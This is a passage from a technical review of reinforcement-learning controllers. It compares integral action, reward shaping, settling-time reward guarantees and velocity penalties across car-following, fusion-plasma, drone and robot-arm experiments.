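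| Reward used to train DDPG | Car following: final gap error | Lane change: final distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.27 m | 0.023 m |
| Quadratic with first sum | 0.0073 m | 0.00018 m |
| Quadratic with second sum | 0.0092 m | 0.00049 m |
| Absolute | 0.0029 m | 0.000055 m |

The sums cut the car's final error by factors of 37 and 29. The absolute reward was even more accurate, but it produced sharp peaks in jerk and made the steering angle vary more abruptly during the lane change. With the sums, the car drove about as smoothly as with the plain quadratic reward.

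The improvement comes from a much stronger incentive to remove the steady-state error. Under the quadratic reward, the 27-centimetre error accounts for about 0.05 of a total penalty of 9.24. With the first sum, c would grow by 0.27 metres at every step after step 125 and reach 128 metres by the end of the episode. The added penalty would total about 73, eight times the rest of the reward. Even discounted at 0.99 per step from step 125, it would come to 3.4, compared with 0.011 for the quadratic error term.

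The policies trained with the sums scored slightly worse than −9.24, at −9.30 and −9.44. The paper does not specify whether these totals include the new penalty. Under the first rule, a constant error of 7.3 millimetres would add about 0.05 to the penalty, which would explain nearly all of the difference. Under the second rule, the remaining error would add only about 0.01, so that policy probably performed somewhat worse during the transient.

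The method has two weaknesses as a form of integral action. First, the policy observes neither c nor the time. A gap error of 10 centimetres brings a small penalty at step 130 and possibly a large one at step 500, but the observation is identical, so a critic with the same inputs can learn only an average of the two. Second, nothing computes the sum after training, so the policy is again a fixed map from the current observation to a command. On the downhill road, it would settle off its set-point like any other policy without memory. Wang and colleagues did not test such a case, because they kept the lead car at constant speed to minimise other causes of steady-state error.

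*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) describes the classical method, linear-quadratic-integral control, which adds the accumulated error to the state of the linear-quadratic regulator and penalises it in the cost. The paper then uses the negative of the same cost as the reward for its learned controllers.

The other weakness is that a sum of absolute errors can never decrease. If the gap error averaged 3 metres during the first 125 steps and the sum included them, c would be 375 metres. Every later step would then carry a penalty of at least 3.9, even if the car tracked perfectly. This may be why training went poorly when the sum started at the beginning. Starting the sum late avoids the problem only for a single manoeuvre. If the lead car changed its speed at step 200, the first rule would add the whole new transient to c.

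A signed sum would unwind as positive and negative errors cancelled, but it creates a worse incentive for the car. Suppose the car starts 5 metres too far back on a flat road, and the reward penalises the square of the signed sum. To bring the sum back to zero, the car has to drive closer than the safe distance for a while, so that negative errors offset the earlier positive ones. Classical integral action has the same side effect here if the sum starts at zero, because the settled car needs no command and so the sum must end at zero. An engineer who wants integral action in the car has to move the set-point outward or start the sum only once the car is near the set-point.

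### Accumulated error in the observation

The TCV (Tokamak à Configuration Variable) in Lausanne is a fusion device that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, in a ring-shaped chamber. Its control system sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coil circuits to shape the plasma, keep it in place and maintain its electric current.

Tracey and colleagues trained feed-forward policies that receive 92 sensor measurements and the desired plasma configuration, and that issue new voltages 10,000 times per second. Earlier policies of this kind had left a marked bias in the plasma current. To reduce it, they gave the policy an extra input, the average current error since the start:

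average error at step t = (1/t)·(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_t)

They chose the average over the sum because it keeps the numbers fed to the network in a convenient range.

They tested the input in simulation, on a task where the plasma starts close to its constant targets and has to stay there for one second. They trained three policies with the average error and three without it. Those with it had considerably less bias in the plasma current and slightly larger but comparable errors in plasma shape. The earlier policies received no explicit error signal and had to infer the current error from raw measurements. Some of the improvement may therefore come from being given the error directly, in any form.

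Tracey and colleagues also ran new policies on the real TCV, but those experiments tested reward changes and a faster training method. They report no comparison on the machine between policies with and without the average error.

An average is also weaker than a sum. If the error stays constant, the average levels off at that error, so it doesn't keep changing the command. If the policy removes the error, the average halves each time the elapsed time doubles, and any command that depends on it fades too. This matters little in a TCV experiment, which lasts one or two seconds, but it would matter for a car on a long slope.

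Many designers use a leaky sum, which loses a fixed fraction of its value at every step. With I(t) = 0.99·I(t−1) + e, a constant error makes I settle at 100·e. Because the settled sum is just a multiple of the present error, the controller still needs a constant error to counter a constant load. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), a paper on steering language models with feedback, proves that leaky integral action in a linear controller reduces the offset but does not remove it.

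The leak is still useful in practice. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV* (2023) includes one to limit windup. *Model-assisted Reinforcement Learning of a Quadrotor* (2023) uses a decaying sum of errors in its reward and reports too many oscillations without the decay.

In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) tested a policy that controlled the roll and pitch of a real, small fixed-wing drone by moving two control surfaces. The policy observed leaky sums of both errors with a factor of 0.99, along with its previous commands and the last ten sets of measurements. This worked in simulation, but a steady-state error remained in flight. Removing the leak, shaping the rewards and making other changes did not eliminate the error, but shifting the reference given to the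 policy did.

The reward in these experiments may have contributed. It is at its maximum for any roll or pitch error up to 3 degrees, so a permanent error inside that band doesn't reduce it, and training does little to encourage use of the sum. But shaped rewards didn't help either, so the band is probably not the whole explanation. A learned policy can ignore an input or use it in a way that works only in the simulator, whereas a classical controller has its integral gain built in.

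### A learned integrator in the action

Weber and colleagues put the sum after the network. They doubled the number of outputs, so that every actuator has one output that acts directly and one that feeds an integrator. The command is

u(k) = u_P(k) + T_I·[ u_I(0) + u_I(1) + … + u_I(k) ]

where u_P is the direct output, u_I the integrated one and T_I a scaling factor. The network decides what to integrate, and nothing forces u_I to be proportional to the error. But the command can only settle when u_I is zero. If training makes u_I zero exactly where the error is zero, the integrator holds the right command for any constant load. If u_I reaches zero at a slightly different error, that error remains.

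To prevent windup, the method reduces the integrator's stored value whenever the total command leaves the permitted range of −1 to 1. With the paper's setting of 0.66, a total command of 1.3 lowers the stored value by 0.66 times the 0.3 excess, or about 0.2.

The network could still hold a constant command through u_P without using the integrator. To discourage this, the reward includes terms proportional to −√|u_P| and −√|u_I| during the first part of training. Holding a constant command through u_P then incurs a penalty at every step, while the integrator can hold it with u_I at zero and no penalty. The weights of both terms later fall linearly to zero, because a permanent penalty on control effort could itself cause steady-state error.

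They tested the method in simulation on the two electrical tasks from the previous section. In the grid task, an inverter has to keep the voltage constant while the load changes unpredictably. In the motor task, the controller has to bring the motor's currents to set-points that change occasionally. For each task, they trained another 550 controllers with the integrator and compared the best one with the best plain DDPG controller and a PI controller, which combines a proportional and an integral term. The table shows average rewards, where zero would be perfect.

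| Test | DDPG | DDPG with integrator | PI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, changing load, 10 s | −0.0572 | −0.0322 | −0.0332 |
| Grid, settled | −0.0528 | −0.0273 | −0.0276 |
| Motor, changing set-point, 1 s | −0.1443 | −0.0745 | −0.0371 |
| Motor, settled | −0.1236 | −0.0473 | −0.0002 |

In the grid task, adding the integrator let the learned controller match the PI controller in the steady state, and the learned controller reacted faster to sudden load changes. In the motor task, the learned controller also beat the PI controller in the three set-point changes the paper examines closely, but the PI controller settled far more accurately and did better over the whole test.

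Weber and colleagues report that the integrator reduced the steady-state error by up to 52%, but by their own averages, the penalty after settling fell by 48% in the grid task and 62% in the motor task. The paper's percentages, 52% and 38%, match the shares of the penalty that remained. Because the reward takes the square root of the error, the error itself fell by a larger percentage. If it was constant and equal in all components, it fell by about 73% in the grid task and 85% in the motor task, where it dropped from 1.5% of the current limit to about 0.2%.

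These results describe the best of 550 controllers. Training with the integrator was slower and gave more variable results. In the motor task, the median controller was slightly worse with the integrator than without. The comparison also favours the new method in one respect, because the plain DDPG controllers used training settings found in a search that included the integrator's parameters.

### Accumulated error outside the policy

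Shifting the reference worked for the fixed-wing drone, but the idea predates that work. *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reported a steady-state error of 1.3 centimetres in simulation and noted that a constant offset could easily reduce it. A constant offset is correct for only one load, but integral action can adjust the offset during operation.

*Adviser-Actor-Critic* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) corrects steady-state error with an "adviser", a classical controller that combines the present error, its sum and its rate of change into an artificial error. The policy receives this in place of the real error and acts as though its goal were somewhere else. Suppose a drone with a target roll angle of 5 degrees settles at 4.5 degrees, and that moving the goal by 1 degree moves the drone by 0.9 degrees. Adding the 0.5-degree error to the goal brings the drone to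 4.95 degrees, and adding the remaining 0.05 degrees reduces the error to 0.005 degrees. In this simple case, repeated corrections converge as long as the drone moves in the same direction as the goal and by less than twice as much.

Chen and colleagues prefer the adviser because they argue that effective reward terms are hard to design, and that adding accumulated error to the observations enlarges the network's input, does not always help, and can cause overshoot and oscillation. The adviser also accumulates error and can cause the same problems if its gain is too high, but an engineer can check its stability with standard methods if a simple linear model describes the policy and the drone together.

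In a test on a real 1.4-kilogram quadcopter with a roll target of 5 degrees, the drone failed to reach the target without the adviser but settled there precisely with it. This is direct evidence from hardware, but it covers only one manoeuvre, and the paper does not report the number of repeated flights.

The largest recent hardware campaign is less informative about accumulated error. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a policy to control the height of the plasma in a Chinese fusion device. They added an accumulated error from outside the policy, which they describe as an extra observation, a small correction to the policy's voltage, or both. They trained the policy on a simulation of one experiment and tested it on a simulation of another, where the plasma had to rise by 50 millimetres,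 stay there and return.

| Controller | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Effective coil voltage (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 14.14 | 24.4 |
| Learned policy with accumulated error | 3.06 | 30.3 |
| Linear-quadratic regulator | 96.07 | 37.7 |
| Linear-quadratic regulator with accumulated error | 9.20 | 36.8 |
| Conventional controller with integral action | 6.67 | 35.7 |

Using the accumulated error cut the learned policy's error by 78% but took 24% more voltage. It helped the linear-quadratic regulator even more, which suggests that the mismatch between the two experiments caused much of the error. The regulator was designed for the first experiment, and in the second it never stayed within 5 millimetres of its target long enough to count as settled.

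Learned control kept the plasma stable in more than ten experiments on the real device. In seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared 100 milliseconds of conventional control with the following 100 milliseconds of learned control. The average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres for both, and the learned policy used less voltage every time. They did not test policies with and without the accumulated error against each other on the device, so its effect is known only from simulation. In one experiment, tracking became visibly worse when the plasma current ramped down, and they expect that correcting this will take more than integral action.

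### Whether a better reward is enough

Weber and colleagues concluded that reward design alone is not enough, but Wang and colleagues consider a new reward the easier solution and got within a centimetre of the set-point with it. The experiments contain different sources of error, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

The simulated car needed no command once it had settled, so a policy without memory could hold the set-point exactly, and a steeper reward was enough to bring the trained policy close to that. In the grid task, the load changed and the policy did not observe it directly. When the correct command depends on something the observations don't reveal, no reward can make a memoryless policy produce two different commands from the same observation. The motor task had no unknown load, but the learned controllers still missed their set-points because of weaknesses in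 what the network had learned. Even with the integrator, they did not match the PI controller.

In real flights reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Quadcopter Controller* (2024), a small Crazyflie quadrotor flew a circle of 1 metre radius in 6 seconds. A learned policy with no integral memory had a tracking error of 0.18 metres, the same as a classical controller with an integral term. This is weak evidence that a controller can do without accumulated error. A drone on a circle never settles, so the test measures how quickly the controllers follow a moving target, and the classical controller used default gains. Kunapuli and colleagues' tuned classical controller settled closer to its target than their learned policy, which observed only present errors.

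The argument about memory would be easy to test directly. An experimenter could put the car trained with one of the accumulated rewards on a slope it had not met in training, and compare it with a car whose policy observes the sum or whose set-point shifts with the sum. If the argument is right, the first car would settle off its set-point by an amount that grows with the slope, and its distance would be above or below the safe distance depending on whether the road goes up or down.

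## Reward shaping and what it changes

Reward shaping means adding or changing reward terms to speed up learning or make the result more precise. Wang and colleagues made their simulated car 37 times more accurate by adding a penalty to a reward that already ranked accurate driving highest. A new term can change which policy has the highest return, or it can leave the best policy the same but change which policy the training algorithm finds. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) notes that researchers have settled much of the theory about the best policy but have only limited theoretical results on whether a shaped reward is easier to learn from.

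### A bonus for making progress

Suppose an engineer wants the car to close its gap error faster and adds a bonus of 1 for every metre by which the error shrinks, with no deduction when it grows. A car that stays at its set-point earns no bonus, but one that drifts 1 metre away and comes back earns 1, and it can repeat this until the episode ends. Over a smooth 10-second cycle, the car's quadratic reward deducts only about 0.2 for gap error, commands and jerk. Each cycle therefore adds about 0.8 to the total reward, so the policy that maximises reward keeps drifting away and back instead of settling at the set-point.

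In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a controller to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres' radius around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the 1999 paper of the same name. That paper explained the failure and offered a remedy.

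### Potential-based shaping

In that paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) start from a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. For a step from state s to state s′, the shaping term is

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The car gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. Over the first three steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

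[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel because each is added once and subtracted once, so the discounted shaping rewards over T steps sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term approaches zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀).

The shaping term's total contribution to the return depends only on the starting state. It therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount, leaving the ranking of policies and the gaps between their returns unchanged. The exact values that the critic estimates change from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so the differences between actions in the same state also stay the same.

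For the car, suppose Φ = −|e|, where e is the gap error in metres, and each 1-metre movement takes a single step. Moving 1 metre away from the set-point gives 0.99·(−1) − 0 = −0.99. Moving back gives 0 − (−1) = 1, which is worth 0.99 after one step of discounting, so the two rewards sum to zero. A real car needs many steps to move a metre, but the potentials along the way cancel in the same way.

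A car that stays 1 metre off its set-point receives −0.99 + 1 = 0.01 at every step. With discounting, this adds up to 1 over an unlimited time, the same as the car would have gained by closing the error at once. A potential-based term therefore adds no incentive to remove a steady-state error. If the original reward favours a small error because it saves control effort, the best policy will still leave that error, however steep the potential is. A reward that uses −|e| directly penalises the error at every step and can change the best policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two forms of the same tracking reward on a simulated humanoid robot.

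*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, adding any term that is not potential-based can make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows something more about the machine. Such a term may be harmless for a particular car, but the designer has to check it against that car's dynamics, which is unnecessary for a potential-based term because it is safe for all dynamics.

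### Episode ends and changing potentials

When an episode ends early, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) in the proof no longer vanishes, and it depends on when and where the policy ends the episode. Suppose the engineer uses Φ = 100 − |e| and ends each episode when the gap error reaches 15 metres. A car that stays at its set-point forever receives a shaping total of −100. A car that falls back to the 15-metre limit in 5 seconds, or 50 steps, receives −100 + 0.99⁵⁰·85, or about −49. Shaping therefore gives the car about 51 more for ending the episode, which is far more than the car would lose under its quadratic reward in a normal run.

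The usual remedy, as Bahrpeyma explains, is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode. Both cars then receive −100. With Φ = −|e|, this rule gives the car a large positive reward on the step at which it crashes, but that reward only returns what the shaping term deducted while the error grew. The original reward still needs a penalty for the crash.

Time limits raise the same issue. If the learner treats the time limit as a true ending and Φ = −|e| keeps its value there, each metre of final error lowers the return by γᵀ, where T is the number of steps in the episode. That is 0.13 for a 20-second episode with 200 steps, and 0.002 for the 600 steps that Wang and colleagues used.

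The potential must also depend only on the state, unless the designer updates it carefully. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 extension by Devlin and Kudenko for potentials that change during training. The terms in the sum still cancel if Φ(s) is computed with the potential at the time the agent leaves s, and Φ(s′) with the potential at the time it reaches s′. This is easy to get wrong in methods such as DDPG, which reuse stored transitions. If the software keeps an old value of Φ(s) but recomputes Φ(s′) with a newer potential, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost. Recomputing both with the current potential restores the standard form, but the reward the critic learns from then changes with every update.

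### What a potential does for learning

A potential can still affect training a great deal. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 proof by Wiewiora about learners that store one value per state and action in a table. If such a learner chooses actions by comparing their values within each state, the shaping term has the same effect as starting the table at Φ instead of zero, so a good potential gives the learner a head start. The proof does not extend to neural networks in general.

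The ideal potential is the best achievable return from each state. Klassen points out that the best shaped return is then zero everywhere, which is easy to learn. One of the 1999 experiments approximated this potential. A learner had to cross a grid, with a reward of −1 per move. Each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. The potential was the negative of the estimated number of moves remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Ng and colleagues report that potentials of this kind can greatly reduce learning time.

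An engineer could design a better potential for the car because its model is linear and its cost quadratic. The classical regulator directly gives the best return from every state, if the limits on the command are ignored. To detect the 0.007 gained by correcting a 0.3-metre error, the critic needs an accuracy better than 0.1% of the total penalty of about 9. A potential that predicted 90% of that penalty would leave the critic with values of about 0.9 to learn. The gain would still be 0.007, so an accuracy of 0.8% would be enough.

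A poor potential makes learning harder because it adds a pattern to the critic's values that the critic has to learn and then compensate for. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that a potential must be designed carefully, using knowledge of the task, to avoid hindering training. The paper instead uses the learner's current value estimate as the potential, and proves convergence for tabular learners.

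### Rewards that certify a settling time

Potential-based shaping protects whatever ranking the original reward had, including a wrong one. De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues (2023), in *Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, change the ranking deliberately, so that the best policy meets a specification. The engineer chooses three things:

- a goal region, such as all states within the permitted steady-state error
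- a settling time, by which the machine must have entered the region
- a permanence time, before which it must not leave again

The procedure adds a bonus B for every step that ends in the region and a penalty P for every step that leaves it. It also calculates a threshold σ such that any run with a discounted return above σ is certain to meet the specification.

The proof shows that a run that violates the specification can't have a return above σ. Suppose there is no other reward, and let k be the settling time in steps. A run that never enters the region has a return of zero. One that enters too late has a return of at most B·γᵏ/(1 − γ), so B must be small enough to keep this at or below σ. A run that enters in time but leaves too early could accumulate nearly B/(1 − γ) before the penalty, so P must be large enough to bring the total down to σ. B must also exceed σ·(1 − γ), or no run could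 have a return above σ. If the engineer already has a reward, the procedure keeps it and adjusts the limits on B and P using its highest and lowest values inside and outside the region.

For the car, with γ = 0.99, σ = 100, a settling time of 125 steps and a permanence time of 600 steps, B must lie between 1 and 3.51. With B = 3.5, a car that enters the region at step 125 and stays has a return of 100.7, while one that enters a step later has 99.6. The penalty P must be at least 103,000 because discounting reduces a penalty at step 600 to 0.24% of its size, and what remains must still cancel most of the return.

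A smaller bonus allows a smaller penalty but makes the test stricter. With B = 1.5, a penalty of about 21,000 is enough, but only runs that enter the region by step 41 exceed the threshold σ. A car that settles at step 100 therefore fails the test even though it meets the specification. A return above σ proves that a run is acceptable, but a run with a lower return may also be acceptable.

The goal region can be asymmetric around the set-point. An engineer could define it as gap errors between 0 and 50 centimetres, with a limit on relative speed. This would exclude a car that settles slightly too close, whereas the quadratic reward penalises a gap that is too short the same as one that is too long by the same amount. The bonus is constant inside the region, so any further reduction in error there depends on the original reward.

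De Lellis and colleagues assume a deterministic machine, a bounded reward and a given starting state. Their guarantee for the best policy also requires that at least one policy can exceed the threshold. Whether one can depends on the machine, since no reward can make a car settle faster than its brakes and engine permit. Training may also fail to find the best policy, so the engineer has to check the one it produces. With a simulator, the engineer can check the settling time directly, without using the return.

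The threshold would be more useful if the critic could apply it without a simulation. The critic can do this when its error is smaller than the distance between the true return and σ. Tabular learners eventually reach that accuracy, but a neural critic is not guaranteed to.

De Lellis and colleagues tested the procedure on two simulated machines, each with five training sessions of 1,000 episodes, a settling time of 500 steps and a permanence time of 1,000. In the first test, a table-based learner had to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The threshold was 10,000, the bonus about 15,200 and the exit penalty about 35 billion. All five policies met the specification. The returns during training seemed to get worse, however, because 5% of the learner's actions were random, and these pushed the pendulum out of the region more often as the learner reached it more often.

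The other test used a neural network to land a simplified spacecraft. All five policies landed it within the time limit, and the average return exceeded the threshold. The exit penalty was about 7 billion, but the critic never had to learn it because the simulator stopped each training episode after a correct landing. The experiment therefore does not show whether a neural critic can handle such a penalty. De Lellis and colleagues say that sparse rewards, with large values in few places, are a drawback for deep learning, and they recommend the smallest bonus and penalty that satisfy the conditions.

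### Loose and strict rewards on a fusion device

Experiments on the TCV fusion device show how much training results can vary when the final reward is identical. Tracey and colleagues gave full reward for errors up to a "good" level and a tenth of the full reward at a "bad" level. In their loose reward, these levels were 0.005 and 0.05, or 0.5 and 5 centimetres if the values are in metres, as the reported errors suggest. In the strict reward, they were 0 and 2.5 centimetres.

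In one simulated task, the plasma started in the right shape and the controller only had to keep it there. The average shape error over five training runs was 0.567 cm with the loose reward and 0.201 cm with the strict one. The loose reward left little to gain from improving further, because it gives 0.98 out of 1 for a single error of 0.567 cm, whereas the strict reward gives 0.68. But changing the reward also changes which policies are best, because the loose reward does not distinguish between errors below half a centimetre.

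A third version of the reward isolates the effect on training. Tracey and colleagues started with a "bad" level of 10 cm and gradually lowered it to 2.5 cm, which made the reward identical to the strict one. The final error was 0.490 ± 0.196 cm (95% confidence interval), compared with 0.201 ± 0.057 cm when the reward was strict throughout. The resulting policies clearly differed, even though both used the same strict reward for the last 40% of training.

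Tracey and colleagues suspect that the critic could not adapt fast enough to a reward that kept changing. Their algorithm learns from stored transitions, and they did not recalculate the old rewards. The controller's actions also became less random during training, which made it harder to find a better policy later.

This seems to contradict Kunapuli and colleagues, who found gradual narrowing essential for their quadrotor. The quadrotor had to fly to its target first, so it needed a wide reward at the start, while the plasma was already in place. PPO, which trained the quadrotor, also collects new experience for each update instead of reusing stored rewards. Either difference could explain the results.

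In the harder task on TCV, the controller had to create two X-points, places where the magnetic field in the plane of the plasma's cross-section is zero, and then bring them together. The table gives averages over five simulated training runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Training | X-point error (cm) | Shape error (cm) | Plasma current error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose reward | 0.669 ± 0.491 | 1.122 ± 1.460 | 0.848 ± 1.710 |
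| Loose, then more of the same | 0.541 ± 0.112 | 0.723 ± 0.159 | 0.502 ± 0.423 |
| Loose, then strict for X-points | 0.289 ± 0.027 | 0.845 ± 0.097 | 0.717 ± 0.624 |
| Strict for X-points from the start | 1.199 ± 1.102 | 4.536 ± 3.268 | 6.143 ± 4.602 |

Training that began with the strict reward usually failed to place the second X-point correctly. For an X-point 5 centimetres off target, moving 1 centimetre closer adds 0.084 to the loose reward but only 0.012 to the strict one. The total reward also follows the worst component closely, so when the X-point term is nearly flat, improving the rest of the plasma shape barely raises the total. The wide confidence interval suggests that the outcome depended on whether a run happened to reach the right configuration.

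Applying the strict reward after ordinary training cut the X-point error by 57%. Part of this reduction came from longer training, since the error was 47% lower than that of controllers trained for the same additional time on the loose reward. The loose-reward controllers did slightly better on shape and current, but the differences are within statistical uncertainty.

The equivalent for the car would be to train first with the quadratic reward and then continue with a narrow term around the set-point. The policy trained with the quadratic reward already settles 27 centimetres from the set-point, which is close enough for a narrow term to provide a useful slope.

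### Success without velocity penalties

Many control rewards penalise velocity as well as position error, on the assumption that the machine will otherwise rush past its target. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, tested whether the reward needs such a term. They trained controllers for seven simulated machines with PPO, using rewards of the form

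r = (position term) − β·(squared velocities)

and varied the weight β. For a two-link pendulum, the position term is 1 − 3·[(1 − cos θ₁) + (1 − cos θ₂)], where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of the links from the vertical.

A controller succeeded if it brought the position error and the velocities below set limits at the same time. For the pendulums, the limits were 0.15 radians and 0.5 radians per second. Zhang and colleagues also measured how long each machine stayed continuously within the limits. The table shows averages over five training runs with β = 0.

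| Machine | Success rate | Longest stay (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum, motor at the middle joint) | 100% | 8.13 |
| Pendubot (two-link pendulum, motor at the base) | 97.3% | 7.00 |
| Pole on a cart | 100% | 7.81 |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 100% | 8.88 |
| Quadcopter | 89.4% | 10.09 |
| Franka robot arm with seven joints | 87.0% | 14.86 |
| Humanoid robot | 99.7% | 6.74 |

The controllers learned to brake because a machine that arrives too fast overshoots and then collects less position reward. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a point that has position q and velocity v. At each step, v is added to q and the command a is added to v, and the reward is −q². The best command is

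a = −q − 2v

The control rule depends on the velocity, although the reward does not. A point at rest at q = 1 first receives the command −1 and starts moving towards zero. One step later its velocity is −1 but its position has not yet changed, so the rule gives +1, and the point arrives at zero with zero velocity. The car's quadratic reward likewise has no term for relative speed, yet the car learns to match the lead car's speed.

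The policy has to observe the velocity. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from the observations without changing the reward, the double pendulum still reached its target in 99.5% of attempts, but its longest stay there fell from 8.88 seconds to 0.017 seconds. The Pendubot and the quadcopter failed almost completely. A force that depends only on position acts like a spring, and a mass on a spring without friction never comes to rest. Zhang and colleagues prove this more generally for smooth policies without memory in systems with no other source of damping. The robot arm and the humanoid lost only about a fifth of their time on target, because the arm's built-in joint controllers and the humanoid's contact with the ground provided damping.

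Velocity penalties have a better justification in classical trajectory optimisation, where a numerical solver searches for a single sequence of commands. The solver relies on the curvature of the cost, which PPO doesn't use, and a cost without a velocity term can be flat in some directions. For the Acrobot, a moderate penalty raised the average time upright from 1.41 seconds to between 3.2 and 3.4. The Pendubot barely stayed upright without a penalty and reached 3.8 seconds with β near 2. Very large penalties also made the solver fail on both machines.

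### Why large velocity penalties break training

As β increased, the learned controllers eventually got worse. At the largest weight tested, the Acrobot and the double pendulum never succeeded, the robot arm's longest stay fell from 14.86 to 1.46 seconds, and the humanoid's fell from 6.74 to 0.09 seconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the critic. A squared velocity has no upper limit, so random actions during training occasionally produce very large penalties. Because the critic minimises its squared error, these rare cases influence it far more than ordinary ones.

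They tested the explanation by capping the sum of squared velocities at 4 and leaving the rest of the reward unchanged. Each row of the next table comes from one training run. The return targets are the values the critic has to learn.

| Machine and reward | Longest stay (s) | Mean return target | Size of lowest return target | Critic's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot, β = 0 | 6.87 | 31.9 | 910 | 320 |
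| Pendubot, β = 1 | 0.018 | −928 | 3,010,000 | 26,500,000 |
| Pendubot, β = 1, capped | 5.72 | −245 | 1,150 | 1,040 |
| Robot arm, β = 0 | 14.58 | 94.5 | 69 | 0.5 |
| Robot arm, β = 1 | 0.008 | −819 | 1,910 | 1,090 |
| Robot arm, β = 1, capped | 9.46 | −99 | 187 | 149 |

For the Pendubot, the lowest return was more than 3,000 times the average. Each training update used about 2.5 million transitions, and roughly seven such returns among them would be enough to account for the critic's entire error.

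The cap also changes which policy is best, so its effect does not prove that the critic was the only problem. Swinging up a pendulum takes speed, and with a large enough penalty, letting it hang may earn more reward. The cap removes this obstacle along with the extreme returns. The robot arm is a clearer case because reaching the target was still the better policy, but training failed to find it. At β = 1, moving all seven joints by 0.5 radians over 2 seconds incurs a velocity penalty of about 0.44 per step, while staying put incurs at least 1.5 per step for the wrong posture.

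Capping helped both machines, but both did better with no velocity penalty. The return during training would not have been a reliable sign of the failures, because each β defines a different reward, and Zhang and colleagues note that a controller can reach a respectable return by moving slowly and stopping short of its target.

The results also bear on large penalties for crashes. Massiani and colleagues left open whether a large failure penalty would disturb a neural critic's values for safe states. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar effect when rare, very large penalties ruined the critic's estimates and, with them, the controller. An exit penalty of several billion, like those De Lellis and colleagues calculated, could have the same effect the first time a neural learner received it.

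### A target that leaves one joint free

A velocity term did help when the position term left part of the task undefined. The Franka arm has seven joints, but the position and orientation of its gripper fix only six quantities, so the elbow can move while the gripper stays still. In the main experiment, the reward specified a target angle for every joint, but Zhang and colleagues also tried a reward that specified only the gripper's position and orientation.

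With that reward and β = 0, the arm brought its gripper to the target but kept moving its joints, which did not reduce the reward because the gripper stayed in place. Joint speed was within the limit only 8.8% of the time, compared with 75.9% when every joint had a target. A velocity weight of 0.001 raised the share to 77.5% and the longest stay to 15.1 seconds. Large weights made both versions perform worse.

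The car's reward has no comparable omission when the lead car drives at constant speed, since keeping the gap error at zero also fixes the car's speed. A penalty on jerk or on changes in the command, by contrast, is meant to change the best policy, because smooth driving is part of the specification.

### Whether a velocity term speeds up learning

Engel and Babuška argued in 2014 that too small a velocity weight slows learning. Zhang and colleagues found no need for a velocity penalty, but they mainly measured the finished controllers. In their experiments, returns rose quickly with a small velocity penalty or none, so there was no sign of slow learning. They did not measure how many samples a controller needed under each reward to reach a given level of control.

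Engel and Babuška's arm learned from 20,000 samples, about seven minutes of movement, whereas each of Zhang and colleagues' controllers, apart from the humanoid's, used about 5.7 billion. A velocity term immediately rewards braking, but with a position reward the learner has to discover the benefit of braking from later overshoots. This delay might matter with 20,000 samples but not with billions. Another difference is that only Zhang and colleagues used neural networks.

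The velocity penalty may also have reduced accuracy in the 2014 experiment, because it gave the policy that stopped at the wrong angle its advantage over the accurate one. Engel and Babuška did not train the arm without a velocity penalty, and Zhang and colleagues did not train with small amounts of data, so an engineer training on real hardware, where samples are slow to collect, has no direct evidence on whether to include one.

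## Unstable and oscillating actions

Learned controllers often reverse their commands many times per second when the task doesn't require it. The reversals overheat motors, wear out actuators and make a car uncomfortable to ride in, even when the tracking error is small. Engineers call such a controller unstable, but they also use the word for two other problems. A closed loop is unstable if the plant's deviations grow over time, as when a car swings further past its set-point on every cycle. Training is unstable if the policy fails to settle, as with the square-root reward on Engel and Babuška's robot arm. A controller's actions can oscillate even if the closed loop doesn't diverge and training converged.

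### How oscillation can become divergence

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the oscillation in a very simple task where the command is added directly to the position, so the best command equals the current error. The trained policies behaved more like a switch. They gave a large command with the same sign as the error for almost any error, and kept jumping back and forth across the target.

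In this task, a command of k times the error multiplies the error by 1 − k at every step. With k = 1, the error disappears in one step. With k between 1 and 2, the position alternates around the target in shrinking swings. With k above 2, the swings grow until the command reaches its limits, and then continue at a constant size.

If each command takes effect one step late, the threshold for growing swings falls from k = 2 to k = 1, and the system never settles even at k = 1, the ideal value without a delay.

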